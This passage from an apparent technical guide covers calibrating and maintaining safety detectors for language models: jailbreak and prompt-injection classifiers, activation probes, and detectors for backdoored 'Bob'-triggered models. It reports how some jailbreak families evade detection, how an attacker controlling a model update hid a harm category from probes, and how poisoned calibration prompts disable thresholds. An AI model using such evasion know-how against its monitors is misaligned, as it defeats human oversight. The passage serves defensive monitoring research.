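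Similar gaps appeared in the other detectors. In 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%. MTK on Llama-3 had a mean AUROC of 0.962 but caught an average of 17.4% of each family at a 1% budget. The highest average TPR for any internal detector was 41.6%.

No reasonable threshold on high scores could catch some of the missed attacks. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.090, meaning that these attacks nearly always scored lower than normal prompts. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the models, even at the 1% budget, because the strange suffixes made the text improbable. It caught few attacks written in fluent language, so it would be more useful alongside an internal signal than in place of one.

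*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three supervised text classifiers for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads. Each classifier's threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary direct prompts. At the same thresholds, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97% on other kinds of attack. The classifiers assigned the missed attacks an average attack probability of at most 0.01, so lowering the threshold slightly would have caught few of them.

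These tests may overstate how well the detectors would do against a determined attacker, because Tehabsim and colleagues used published jailbreaks and did not let attackers adapt to the detectors. They also counted attack prompts rather than harmful answers, and a missed prompt doesn't necessarily lead to harm. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automated judge had rated harmful, only three met a stricter standard of practical harm.

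### Changing the reference examples

To see how much the reference examples matter, Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 random seeds, which determined the choice of anchors, attack prompts and decision trees. Average AUROC changed little, but on Mistral the TPR for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. Changing only the anchors produced the same range. The seed in the released software gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth, so results from that seed alone overstate MTK's usual performance. Some of the variation in TPR could come from the limited number of test prompts.

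They then replaced 200 of the 800 malicious anchors in each bank with prompts resembling SAA attacks, none of which were test prompts. As a control, they replaced the same 200 anchors with ordinary harmful prompts instead. After each change, they refitted the detector and recalibrated its threshold. Each cell below shows the TPR for SAA, followed by the average TPR for the other eleven families, both averaged over three banks.

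| Anchors | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-like replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

The SAA-like anchors closed the gap on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but detection of other attacks fell by 6 to 7 percentage points. On Mistral, they lowered detection of SAA and almost eliminated detection of the other attacks. An operator who adds examples of a newly discovered attack therefore has to retest detection of all the old attacks.

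MTK's formula helps explain the change. For the ten nearest benign anchors, the average rank at a layer is

average rank = 5.5 + (1/10) Σ *m*(*j*)

where *m*(*j*) is the number of malicious anchors nearer to the prompt than its *j*-th nearest benign anchor. If 200 SAA-like anchors are all nearer than any benign one, the average rises from its minimum of 5.5 to 205.5. The new anchors probably gave SAA prompts unusually high ranks, which the decision trees could then isolate.

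With the original anchors on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts looked more benign than normal prompts because they had fewer malicious anchors ahead of their benign neighbours. MTK's decision trees give such a trajectory a lower score because it is less unusual than one that passes close to many malicious anchors.

Accidental features of the reference data can affect the results too. The malicious anchors for Llama-2 included three formatting artefacts that often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 random draws, banks with more of these artefacts gave higher AUROCs for SAA, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Replacing the artefacts with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC. The artefacts mostly affected the overall ranking and explained little of the low TPR at the 5% budget.

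### Gao's audit of four tasks

Gao tested activation probes on four tasks, using the order-statistic rule to set thresholds with 95% confidence. All the probes were supervised, so the audit is better evidence about whether calibrated thresholds work than about label-free scores. The table lists the main activation probe's FPR followed by its TPR.

| Task | Independent normal cases for calibration | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
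|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Predicting refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| Predicting whether an agent will follow planted instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Predicting whether a browser agent will fail | 23 | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

The browser task had only 23 calibration cases, too few to set a threshold for either the 5% or the 10% budget. The high-stakes task had 69, which was enough, but the threshold for the 5% budget had to be the highest calibration score. On average, a new normal case exceeds the highest of 69 such scores only 1 time in 70, or 1.4% of the time. The threshold for the 10% budget had a false-positive rate of only 2.0% and caught 64.6% of the high-stakes requests, compared with 50.0% for the 5% budget's threshold. More calibration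 data would probably have allowed a lower threshold that still met the 5% budget.

For refusals, too little separation was the main obstacle at the 5% false-positive budget. Removing the safety margin from the threshold raised the TPR only from 71.9% to 74.8%. At the 10% budget, an experimental version of the probe, trained to concentrate on low false-positive rates, raised the TPR to 81.1% and lowered the FPR to 6.7%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. Gao had already seen the test results before trying this version, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered the TPR to 57.4%.

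In the test with planted instructions, the false positive rate (FPR) was higher than calibration had predicted. Gao set the threshold for the 10% budget at the fifth-highest of 100 safe calibration scores and calculated, with 95% confidence, that its true FPR was at most 8.9%. In the test, 14 of 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%) raised a false alarm. If calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. A detector that used the visible text instead of activations had an FPR of 20.0%, which suggests that the mismatch between calibration and test cases was not specific to activations.

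A different probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget despite an AUROC of 0.922. It caught four at the 10% budget and raised no false alarms at either budget. Too little separation between normal and unsafe scores is one likely cause of the misses, but scarce calibration data also made the threshold strict. For the 5% budget, the rule set the threshold at the second-highest of 100 calibration scores, which a new normal case exceeds only about 2% of the time on average.

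The samples are small, so both rates are quite uncertain. With no detections in 38 unsafe cases, the true TPR could be as high as about 9%. The realised FPR was 18.7%, with a 95% interval of 10.6% to 29.3%. Before the test, Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases, and so labelled the evidence insufficient rather than adding cases afterwards. The browser test also had only 28 normal cases, one fewer than required.

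The definition of a case also mattered. When Gao examined the ten attempts at each planted instruction separately rather than as a single case, only four of the ten had enough calibration cases for a 5% threshold. The text-based detector's false positive rate at the 5% budget also varied by application. It was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on Slack tasks, where both false alarms occurred.

For refusals, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. At the 5% budget, the probe's FPR was 1.8% and its TPR was 70.6% on the 762 new requests, so the overlap had little effect. Gao also set a target of at least 80% TPR at both budgets, and no probe in the audit met it.

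### A checklist for finding the cause

1. **Count the independent normal cases used for calibration.** If there are fewer than the minimum for the budget, or if the rule leaves most of the budget unused, collect more normal cases. Until then, accept a larger budget or run without an alarm.
2. **Compare the realised FPR for each source of traffic with the range that chance allows.** A rate outside that range points to a mismatch. Recalibrate on recent normal traffic from the sources the detector will monitor, with separate thresholds if their scores differ.
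3. **Check the TPR for each kind of problem at a diagnostic threshold that meets the budget on the test data.** If it is still low, the detector has too little separation. Change the score or the reference examples, or add a different signal. If the missed problems score just below the threshold, a looser budget with a second check may also work.
4. **Repeat the test on fresh data after any change.** Include every source of normal traffic and every kind of problem, because a change that fixes one gap can open another.

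## Keeping a threshold valid when the traffic or the model changes

A threshold that has passed its tests is valid only for the model and traffic used in them. Users later ask for different things (a traffic shift), and operators fine-tune, compress or replace the model (a model change). Either can raise the false-alarm rate, but they need different repairs, so the operator first has to find out which happened.

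### Telling the two causes apart

The operator should save the full text of a fixed set of normal inputs and run them through the detector after every update. If their scores move, the model or the software around it has changed. If their scores stay the same while live alarms become more frequent, the traffic has changed.

Suppose 20 of 2,000 stored inputs (1%) score above τ, and live alarms rise from 1% to 4% of requests after a model update. If 60 stored inputs now score above τ, the update explains at least part of the rise. The operator can raise τ until only 20 stored inputs score above it. If the new threshold still flags 2% of live requests, the traffic has changed as well.

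*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested this check on supervised probes in 156 combinations of model update, dataset and layer. Counting the stored prompts above the old threshold identified 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. A check based on AUROC identified 2% of the cases with such a change.

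The operator should compare how many stored inputs exceed τ, allowing for chance, rather than expect identical scores. When Shire and Kim ran the same weights on two types of graphics processor, the activations were identical at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. Scores on generated answers, such as semantic entropy, also vary because the software samples new answers each time.

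An update can also change the text the model receives. In three of the updates Shire and Kim studied, the new version came with a different system prompt or chat format. Stored inputs should go through the same formatting as live requests. Rescoring them once in the old format shows how much of the change in scores came from the format.

If the stored scores haven't changed, the extra live alarms could be false or could come from more real problems. Reviewing a random sample of alarms helps show which. If alarms double and the share of real ones halves, the extra alarms are nearly all false. If the share of real ones rises, the detector is catching more problems, and the operator should keep τ unchanged.

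### Reweighting the calibration examples

When the mix of harmless requests changes, the operator can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble current traffic. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, turn each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and train a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from current ones, which doesn't require anyone to label the current prompts. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a calibration prompt an 80% chance of being a current one, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

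For an alarm, τ becomes the lowest calibration score for which

(total weight of calibration examples above τ + λ) / (total weight of all calibration examples + λ) ≤ α

Here λ allows for the new case, and Lin and colleagues set it to the largest weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Suppose the operator has 900 English and 100 Spanish calibration examples, a 2% false-positive budget, and a percentile threshold that 10 examples in each language exceed. If Spanish grows to half of all traffic, the expected false-positive rate rises to about 5.6%, because 10% of Spanish requests exceed the threshold. Reweighting for the new traffic gives each English example a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each Spanish example a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The examples above the new threshold can have a total weight of at most 15.1. A higher threshold that five English and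 two Spanish examples exceed is within this limit, because their total weight is 12.8. Its expected false-positive rate is 1.3%.

Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. Its effective sample size is

*n*(eff) = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

which is 360 in this example, down from 1,000. Lin and colleagues prove that λ makes up at least 1/(*n*(eff) + 1) of the total weight. With a 1% budget and an effective sample size below 99, λ alone therefore uses up more than the budget, and the detector can't raise any alarms.

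The method assumes that only the mix of prompts has changed, and that similar prompts have similar scores in both periods. It can't correct for a kind of request that is missing from the calibration set. Problems in current traffic also affect the weights. If attackers start writing in Zulu, the classifier will give more weight to the harmless Zulu examples in the calibration set. If those examples tend to score high, τ rises and the detector misses more of the attacks.

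Lin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions, where the software returns a set of answers that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 models. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. Reweighting raised the median rate for every model and helped most where the shortfall was greatest, but it made the answer sets slightly larger. These results are good evidence for reweighting, but the study didn't test alarm thresholds.

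The method needs a batch of current prompts. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the weights after every request. It keeps several small logistic models trained on periods of different lengths, and gives more influence to those that have recently performed best. It then recomputes the threshold for removing doubtful claims from the language model's answers. *CoFact* assumes that a given claim's chance of being true stays the same while the mix of requests changes.

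The target was for 90% of answers to contain no false claims. On medical questions with simulated shifts, an ordinary conformal threshold achieved 81% to 83%. CoFact achieved 89% to 90%, but kept only about 72% of the claims, compared with 91% for the ordinary threshold. On real conversations in chronological order, CoFact fell short for the first 50 requests and came close to the target only after about 150. Its theoretical guarantee covers the long-run average error and weakens as the traffic changes more, so it offers little protection during a sudden change.

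*Beyond Reactivity* presents another online method, which adjusts the target error rate step by step as queries change. Hu and colleagues note that most online conformal methods require feedback after each prediction on whether it was right, which the operator of a label-free detector seldom has.

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, change the score but keep the conformal rule. Their score measures how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about an answer at each layer. They report a better trade-off between errors and the size of the answer sets, especially when the calibration and test subjects differ, but they don't claim the score restores the guarantee.

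### Separate thresholds for each group

Separate thresholds don't require estimating weights. If the English and Spanish thresholds each flag 2% of normal requests in their own language, the overall rate stays at 2% whatever the mix. This approach requires a reliable way to sort requests, enough normal examples for each group, and stable scores within each group. Attackers can also choose which threshold applies to them, so if the Spanish threshold is much higher, an attack might avoid detection by being written in Spanish.

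In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) let the threshold vary continuously with a prompt's features. They argue that a single threshold can give too little protection on hard prompts and too much on easy ones.

Group thresholds can also go out of date. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) tested thresholds for groups of medical answers after putting more easy questions in the calibration set and more hard ones in the test set. Some groups missed their targets. Reweighting the calibration data by text length and a measure of consistency between answers brought the groups closer, so group thresholds and reweighting can be used together.

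### Rolling percentiles

A rolling percentile resets τ from recent traffic, for example so that 1% of the last week's requests exceed it. It needs no labels or stored examples and adapts to any gradual change in scores. But it relies on the share of real problems staying the same. If that share rises, τ rises with it.

Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day. Scores for normal requests are Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for problem requests have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. The number of problem requests rises slowly from 100 to 5,000 a day. The table compares a rolling threshold that always flags 1% of requests with a fixed threshold set at the start.

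| Real problems a day | Rolling: alarms | Rolling: problems caught | Fixed: alarms | Fixed: problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 74 (74%) | 1,000 | 74 (74%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 628 (63%) | 1,658 | 741 (74%) |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 909 (45%) | 2,390 | 1,481 (74%) |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 994 (20%) | 4,584 | 3,703 (74%) |

With the rolling threshold, the daily number of alarms never changes, so an operator who checks only that number would not notice missed problems rising from 26 to 4,006. Precision rises from 7% to 99%, so the detector even seems to be improving.

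Shire and Kim found a similar effect with real prompts. They carried thresholds across model updates by keeping each one at the same percentile of unlabelled traffic. When 1% of the traffic was harmful, false-positive rates stayed close to the target. When the harmful share rose to 5% at the time of the update, the rates fell to less than a third of the target and the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. With thresholds reset on stored normal prompts, the probes caught 35% to 72%.

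An operator who uses a rolling percentile should therefore keep running the old fixed threshold and compare the two alarm counts. Limiting how far τ can move before someone reviews a sample of requests also prevents a slow rise from going unnoticed.

### Testing for a change in the alarm rate

Daily alarm counts vary by chance, and an operator who checks them often enough will eventually see a rise that means nothing. A sequential test allows for repeated checking. The Shiryaev–Roberts test keeps a running number *R*, which starts at zero. After each request, the software updates it:

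new *R* = (1 + old *R*) × *L*

If the operator wants to detect a rise in the alarm rate from 1% to 2%, *L* is 0.02/0.01 = 2 for a request that raises an alarm and 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99 for one that doesn't. The operator investigates when *R* reaches a limit *A*.

While the alarm rate is 1%, *L* averages 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99), or exactly 1. *R* therefore grows by one per request on average, which guarantees an average of at least *A* requests before a false signal. On a service with a million requests a day, a limit of 100 million gives an average of at least 100 days before a false signal. If the alarm rate doubles, the test detects it in fewer than 5,000 requests on average, or about seven minutes of traffic.

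The guarantee assumes that each request has at most a 1% chance of raising an alarm, regardless of earlier requests. This assumption could fail during a burst of similar requests about a news story, or if the threshold's true alarm rate was 1.3% from the start. The operator can reduce the effect of bursts by sampling requests from different users, and can base the 1% figure on live traffic from a period without known trouble. A second test with an expected rate of 0.5% can detect a fall in the alarm rate. Both tests need a fixed threshold, because a threshold set at a rolling percentile keeps the alarm rate constant.

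A signal shows that the alarm rate has changed but not why, so the operator still has to rescore the stored inputs and review some alarms.

### What model updates do to supervised probes

Most of the direct evidence on model updates comes from supervised probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. The updates included quantization, which stores the weights with less precision; LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small matrices to its weights; and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model. The 2,520 tests covered four kinds of probe, six layers and five training runs for each. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

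| Update | Tests | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, added at run time | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The two ways of applying LoRA gave almost the same result, so the drop in AUROC came from the changed weights and not from how the software served them. Probes retrained on the updated models regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The activations therefore still contained the information, but the old probes were using the wrong direction.

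Losses at a strict false-positive rate were larger than one would expect from the AUROC figures. The next table gives median changes across all updates, including quantization.

| What the probe detects | Large drops | Median change in AUROC | Median change in TPR at a 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
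| High-stakes requests | 21.0% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Refusals | 7.9% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

Each test set had at most about 150 normal examples, so a 1% false-positive rate allowed only one false alarm, which makes the last column imprecise. Duan also didn't measure the actual false-positive rate of a threshold left unchanged after an update.

Shire and Kim measured how model updates change the false-positive rate of linear probes that detect harmful prompts. They set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate before the update. The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests that started from base models, most of which compared a base model with its chat version. In the nine tests of later training steps or new releases, the rate at least doubled in two and more than halved in one. The two groups of tests also used different prompt formats, so the comparison doesn't prove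 that later updates are safer.

The false-positive rate rose most when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but many more normal prompts cross the threshold τ.

Scores can also fall, and users are less likely to report the result. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe's false-positive rate fell by about 95%, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator who saw only the drop in alarms might have mistaken it for an improvement. AUROC hardly changed, falling from 0.978 to 0.973.

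Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored normal prompts brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target value in the first nine tests. The reset didn't always restore detection. For the base-to-chat update with the largest increase, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 39.6% before the update.

The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the reset threshold caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. With a 1% budget, those ten were enough to push τ above every normal score.

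### Realigning the activations

Duan repaired the probes without new labels by translating the new model's activations back into the old model's coordinates. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and save both activations, *h*(old) and *h*(new), at the layer the probe reads.
2. Find a matrix *A* that makes *A* × *h*(new) as close as possible to *h*(old) over all the prompts.
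3. For each new request, multiply the activation by *A* before giving it to the old probe.

Suppose an update swaps two entries, so that a prompt with the activation (3, 1) now has (1, 3). A probe that reads the first entry gives 3 before the update and 1 afterwards. From enough pairs of activations, the software learns an *A* that swaps the entries back, and the probe gives 3 again. The operator needs the old model, or its saved activations, to produce the pairs.

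Duan tried this on 216 cases. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or reached 0.70, which is a fairly lenient standard. Probes for personal information, for example, returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The controls, random rotations and mismatched pairs of activations, made the probes much worse.

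Realignment doesn't reliably restore the threshold. Shire and Kim tested two ways of fitting *A* on 27 updates. With ridge regression, which allows any matrix but penalises large entries, the false-positive rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27. When they allowed only rotations and reflections, it was that far off in 13. The operator should therefore recalibrate τ after realigning, using the realigned scores of stored normal inputs.

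### What may carry over to label-free scores

Neither study tested a label-free score based on a stored mean and covariance. The same mechanism should affect such a score, because the mean and covariance describe normal activations in the old model's coordinates. The effect could be much larger than for a linear probe, because a Mahalanobis distance responds to movement in every direction, while a probe responds only to movement along one.

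Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 100 steps on general instructions, which moved the mean activation by 17.5 standard deviations in total, or about 0.27 per entry. The movement was nearly at right angles to the probe's direction, and the probe's false-positive rate at the worst layer was only 1.44 times its target. The same movement could affect an alarm based on distance from the old mean much more. If the 4,096 entries were independent and Gaussian, it would add 17.5², or 306, to the average squared distance, raising it from 4,096 to 4,402. That is above the 1% cut-off of 4,310, and more than 80% of normal inputs would trigger a false alarm. Real activations are correlated and more widely spread, so the actual rate would probably be lower.

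Min and colleagues' backdoor detector stores a separate mean and standard deviation for every entry at every layer, and all of these can go out of date. The entries that vary least on normal inputs count most toward the score, so a small shift in one of them can raise it considerably.

Recalibrating τ alone would restore the false-positive rate, but the score would still measure distance from the old mean. Suppose normal activations used to centre on 0 along some direction and now centre on 3, while a problem that used to lie at 3 now lies at 0. A score that uses the old mean would give the problem the lowest possible value. After fine-tuning, the operator should therefore refit the mean and covariance on stored normal texts and then calibrate τ on other normal texts, neither of which requires labelled problems.

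Entropy scores don't depend on activation coordinates, but an update can still change how uncertain the model is on normal requests. The operator should therefore check these scores after an update too, including the Calibrated Entropy Score, which its developers claim transfers between models.

### When another model takes over

A label-free method can also work on one model and fail on another, even after refitting. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested several detectors on versions of Mistral 7B trained to give systematically wrong answers when "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It then trained Llama 3.1 8B in the same way. The detectors did about as well as before on the arithmetic tasks but poorly on all the others.

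EleutherAI explains most of the difference by how far apart the "Alice" and "Bob" prompts lie in the model's activations. It measured this separation at each layer as

*S* = (distance between the "Alice" and "Bob" means)² / total variance of the activations

If the means are 2 apart and the total variance is 40, *S* is 4/40, or 0.1. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose with *S* in an S-shaped curve, with a few exceptions. Llama had less separation than Mistral. Two more complex scores, one using a sparse autoencoder and the other using a network that reshapes the activations into a simpler distribution, did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance.

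Llama had also learned the faulty behaviour less strongly. By EleutherAI's measure, the model didn't properly follow the rule for at least one of the names on three of the tasks, so the detection methods may have performed poorly partly because the model lacked clearly faulty behaviour to detect. EleutherAI still considers Llama unambiguously quirky overall and concludes that models could develop important faults that these methods miss.

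An operator couldn't have predicted the failure from normal data, because calculating *S* requires examples of both kinds of prompt. The variance of the model's outputs, the closest substitute that needed no "Bob" examples, explained only about 21% of the variation in *S*. Recalibration wouldn't have revealed the failure either, because even a detector with random scores can have a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, though it then catches only 5% of the problems. After replacing a model, the operator therefore has to test the detector on known problems.

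### When to recalibrate, refit or withdraw

Recalibrating means choosing a new τ from normal examples. Refitting means rebuilding the score from new reference data, and it requires recalibrating afterwards. Withdrawing means turning the alarm off, or at least not relying on it, until the detector passes a new test.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New hardware or software, same weights | Rescore the stored inputs; recalibrate only if the rate above τ has changed |
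| New system prompt, chat format or decoding temperature | Recalibrate, and refit if the stored activations have moved |
| Quantization | Rescore the stored inputs and test some known problems; recalibrate or refit if needed |
| Fine-tuning | Refit, or realign a supervised probe, then recalibrate and test known problems |
| Replacement by another model | Withdraw the old detector, build a new one and test it in full |
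| More false alarms from familiar kinds of harmless request | Reweight the calibration examples or set separate thresholds |
| A new language, tool or product feature | Collect normal examples from it, then recalibrate; refit if they lie far from the reference data |
| More real problems, stored scores unchanged | Leave τ alone and add reviewers or a second check |
| Known problems no longer score above normal inputs | Withdraw, then change the score or the reference data |
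| Too few normal examples to meet the budget | Withdraw until there are enough |

The known problems should include every kind that matters. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the model update and tried to hide one category of harmful prompt from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack lowered detection by at least 10 percentage points in three of five attempts, but the drop didn't show in overall AUROC or the estimated false-positive rate. A later check with 47 to 99 known harmful prompts per category identified all three cases. They designed this check after seeing the attack's results, and it works only for the categories it includes and only while the attacker doesn't know the prompts.

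## Whether label-free detectors or supervised probes hold up better on unfamiliar inputs

The rules for setting and maintaining a threshold work with any score, so an operator still has to choose between a label-free detector and a supervised probe. When new inputs resemble the training data, probes usually catch far more problems than label-free detectors do. Supporters of label-free detectors argue that probes lose this advantage when attackers invent new attacks. Few studies have tested both under the same conditions. Which one holds up better depends on whether the problems or the harmless inputs are unfamiliar.

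### How each kind of detector can fail

A supervised probe may not give a high score to a new kind of problem that differs from normal inputs in a way its training data didn't cover. A label-free detector avoids this weakness but also flags harmless inputs that are merely unfamiliar, like the tax question in Faroese.

Suppose activations have 4,096 independent entries, each Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on normal inputs. Known attacks raise the first entry by 4, so a probe trained on them uses that entry. The table shows how often the probe and the Mahalanobis distance raise an alarm when each has a 5% false-positive rate on normal inputs.

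| Input | Probe | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack: first entry higher by 4 | 99% | 7% |
| New attack: second entry higher by 4 | 5% | 7% |
| New attack: 40 other entries higher by 4 | 5% | nearly 100% |
| Harmless text in a new language: 40 other entries higher by 4 | 5% | nearly 100% |

The distance usually misses a shift in only one of the 4,096 entries because chance variation in the others hides it. It easily detects a shift in many entries, but it gives an attack and a harmless text the same score if they cause equally large shifts.

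A new jailbreak is still a request for something harmful, so it may shift the model's activations partly along the direction the supervised probe learned from old jailbreaks. Harmless text in a new language may also shift them that way and set off the probe. Only tests on real models can show how often either happens.

### What each test changed

This section covers two studies of hallucination as well as the work on jailbreaks and quirky models. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors built on one dataset on another. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) tests a detector called IRIS, built on one topic, on another. The table groups the tests by how their inputs differed from the data used to build the score.

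| Test | New kinds of problem | New kinds of normal input |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, main test | For the label-free detectors, but probably not for the probe | No |
| Chen and colleagues, wider test | As above | Two new harmless collections |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | Twelve families of jailbreak | Real users' prompts, though the threshold came from similar ones |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | False answers from another dataset | Correct answers from the same dataset |
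| Srey and colleagues | False statements on another topic | True statements on the same topic |
| Mallen and colleagues; Johnston and colleagues | "Bob" answers | Harder questions, and in the later study new names |

### What labels add when the harmless inputs are familiar

Chen and colleagues' label-free detector reads the activation at the last token of the model's own answer, so it can raise an alarm only after the model has finished writing. The simpler of its two versions, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

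1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on safe examples, of which the study had about 206,000 per model.
2. Sort the safe examples into between 50 and 200 clusters with similar features.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often on safe data. The number ranges from 25 to 400, depending on the model.
4. For a new answer, find the nearest cluster and compute

score = Σ |*z*(*j*) − μ(*j*)|

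The sum runs over the kept features, where *z* is the new answer's feature vector and μ is the cluster's mean. If the cluster's mean is (2, 0, 1) on three kept features and the new answer has (5, 0, 0), the score is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The other version, LearnedMask-LoRA, picks a separate set of features for each cluster and scores how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation from them.

The test covered six models and three kinds of harm: requests for harmful content, hateful language, and jailbreaks produced by eight methods. The next table gives the TPR at a 5% FPR, averaged over the three kinds of harm, for the five larger models.

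| Detector | Ministral 8B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | 67.5% | 45.7% | 42.9% | 53.5% | 26.4% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 68.5% | 45.0% | 58.1% | 71.9% | 64.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 45.8% | 40.9% | 45.8% | 42.1% | 64.1% |
| Gaussian mixture | 66.4% | 38.1% | 63.9% | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| Supervised probe | 96.4% | 90.5% | 95.7% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

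The best label-free detector for each model missed between five and nine times as many unsafe answers as the probe, although its AUROC was only about 0.04 to 0.08 lower. On the sixth and smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, the best label-free detector caught 35.9% of unsafe answers and the probe caught 87.6%.

This comparison favours the probe in one way, because the probe had labelled unsafe examples, most likely of the same three kinds as the test. Chen and colleagues call the probe a reference ceiling. The table therefore shows how much performance a detector loses by having no labels when labels for the right problems exist. It doesn't show how the probe would do on a kind of harm missing from its labelled examples.

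In other ways the test helped the label-free detectors. The safe data included the harmless parts of the three test collections and the models' refusals of jailbreaks, so the detectors had reference examples very similar to the test inputs. Chen and colleagues also chose the number of clusters and features by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. With 100 clusters on Qwen3, keeping 200 features gave an AUROC of 0.915, while keeping 50 gave 0.378. On Ministral, 50 clusters gave 0.914, while both 25 and 100 gave about 0.77. An operator with no unsafe examples could easily have picked a bad setting.

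The activation layer wasn't tuned this way, and it also affected the results. On jailbreaks alone, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.956 on Llama-3, 0.966 on GPT-oss and 0.828 on Gemma, where a layer nearer the input would have given 0.963. A detector built only from safe examples can therefore rank jailbreaks well above normal answers, but an operator without examples of jailbreaks may not find the layer where it does so.

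### New harmless inputs and a repair that needs labels

FreqMask-KM did much worse once the test included the two harmless collections missing from its safe data. Its AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. A threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe answers also flagged 12.3% to 92.0% of the new harmless ones.

Unfamiliar harmless inputs may not explain the whole fall in AUROC. On Qwen3, a threshold with a 5% FPR on familiar safe answers caught 42.9% of unsafe answers in the main test and 0.0% in the wider one. Adding harmless inputs can't change the share of unsafe answers caught, because neither those answers nor the threshold depends on the harmless inputs. The main test weighted the three kinds of harm equally, while the wider test pooled all the unsafe answers, so a large group of unsafe answers that the detector mostly misses could account for much of the difference.

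The repair uses a small labelled sample to adjust the scores separately in each cluster:

adjusted score = *a*(*c*) × score + *b*(*c*)

where *a*(*c*) and *b*(*c*) are two numbers fitted for cluster *c*. Suppose an answer scores 40 in a cluster where the labelled examples are nearly all harmless, and another scores 25 in a cluster where most are unsafe. If *a* is 0.1 in both, and *b* is −6 in the harmless cluster and −1 in the unsafe one, the adjusted scores are −2 and 1.5. The second answer now ranks higher. Applying the same *a* and *b* everywhere would have kept the old order, and so the old AUROC.

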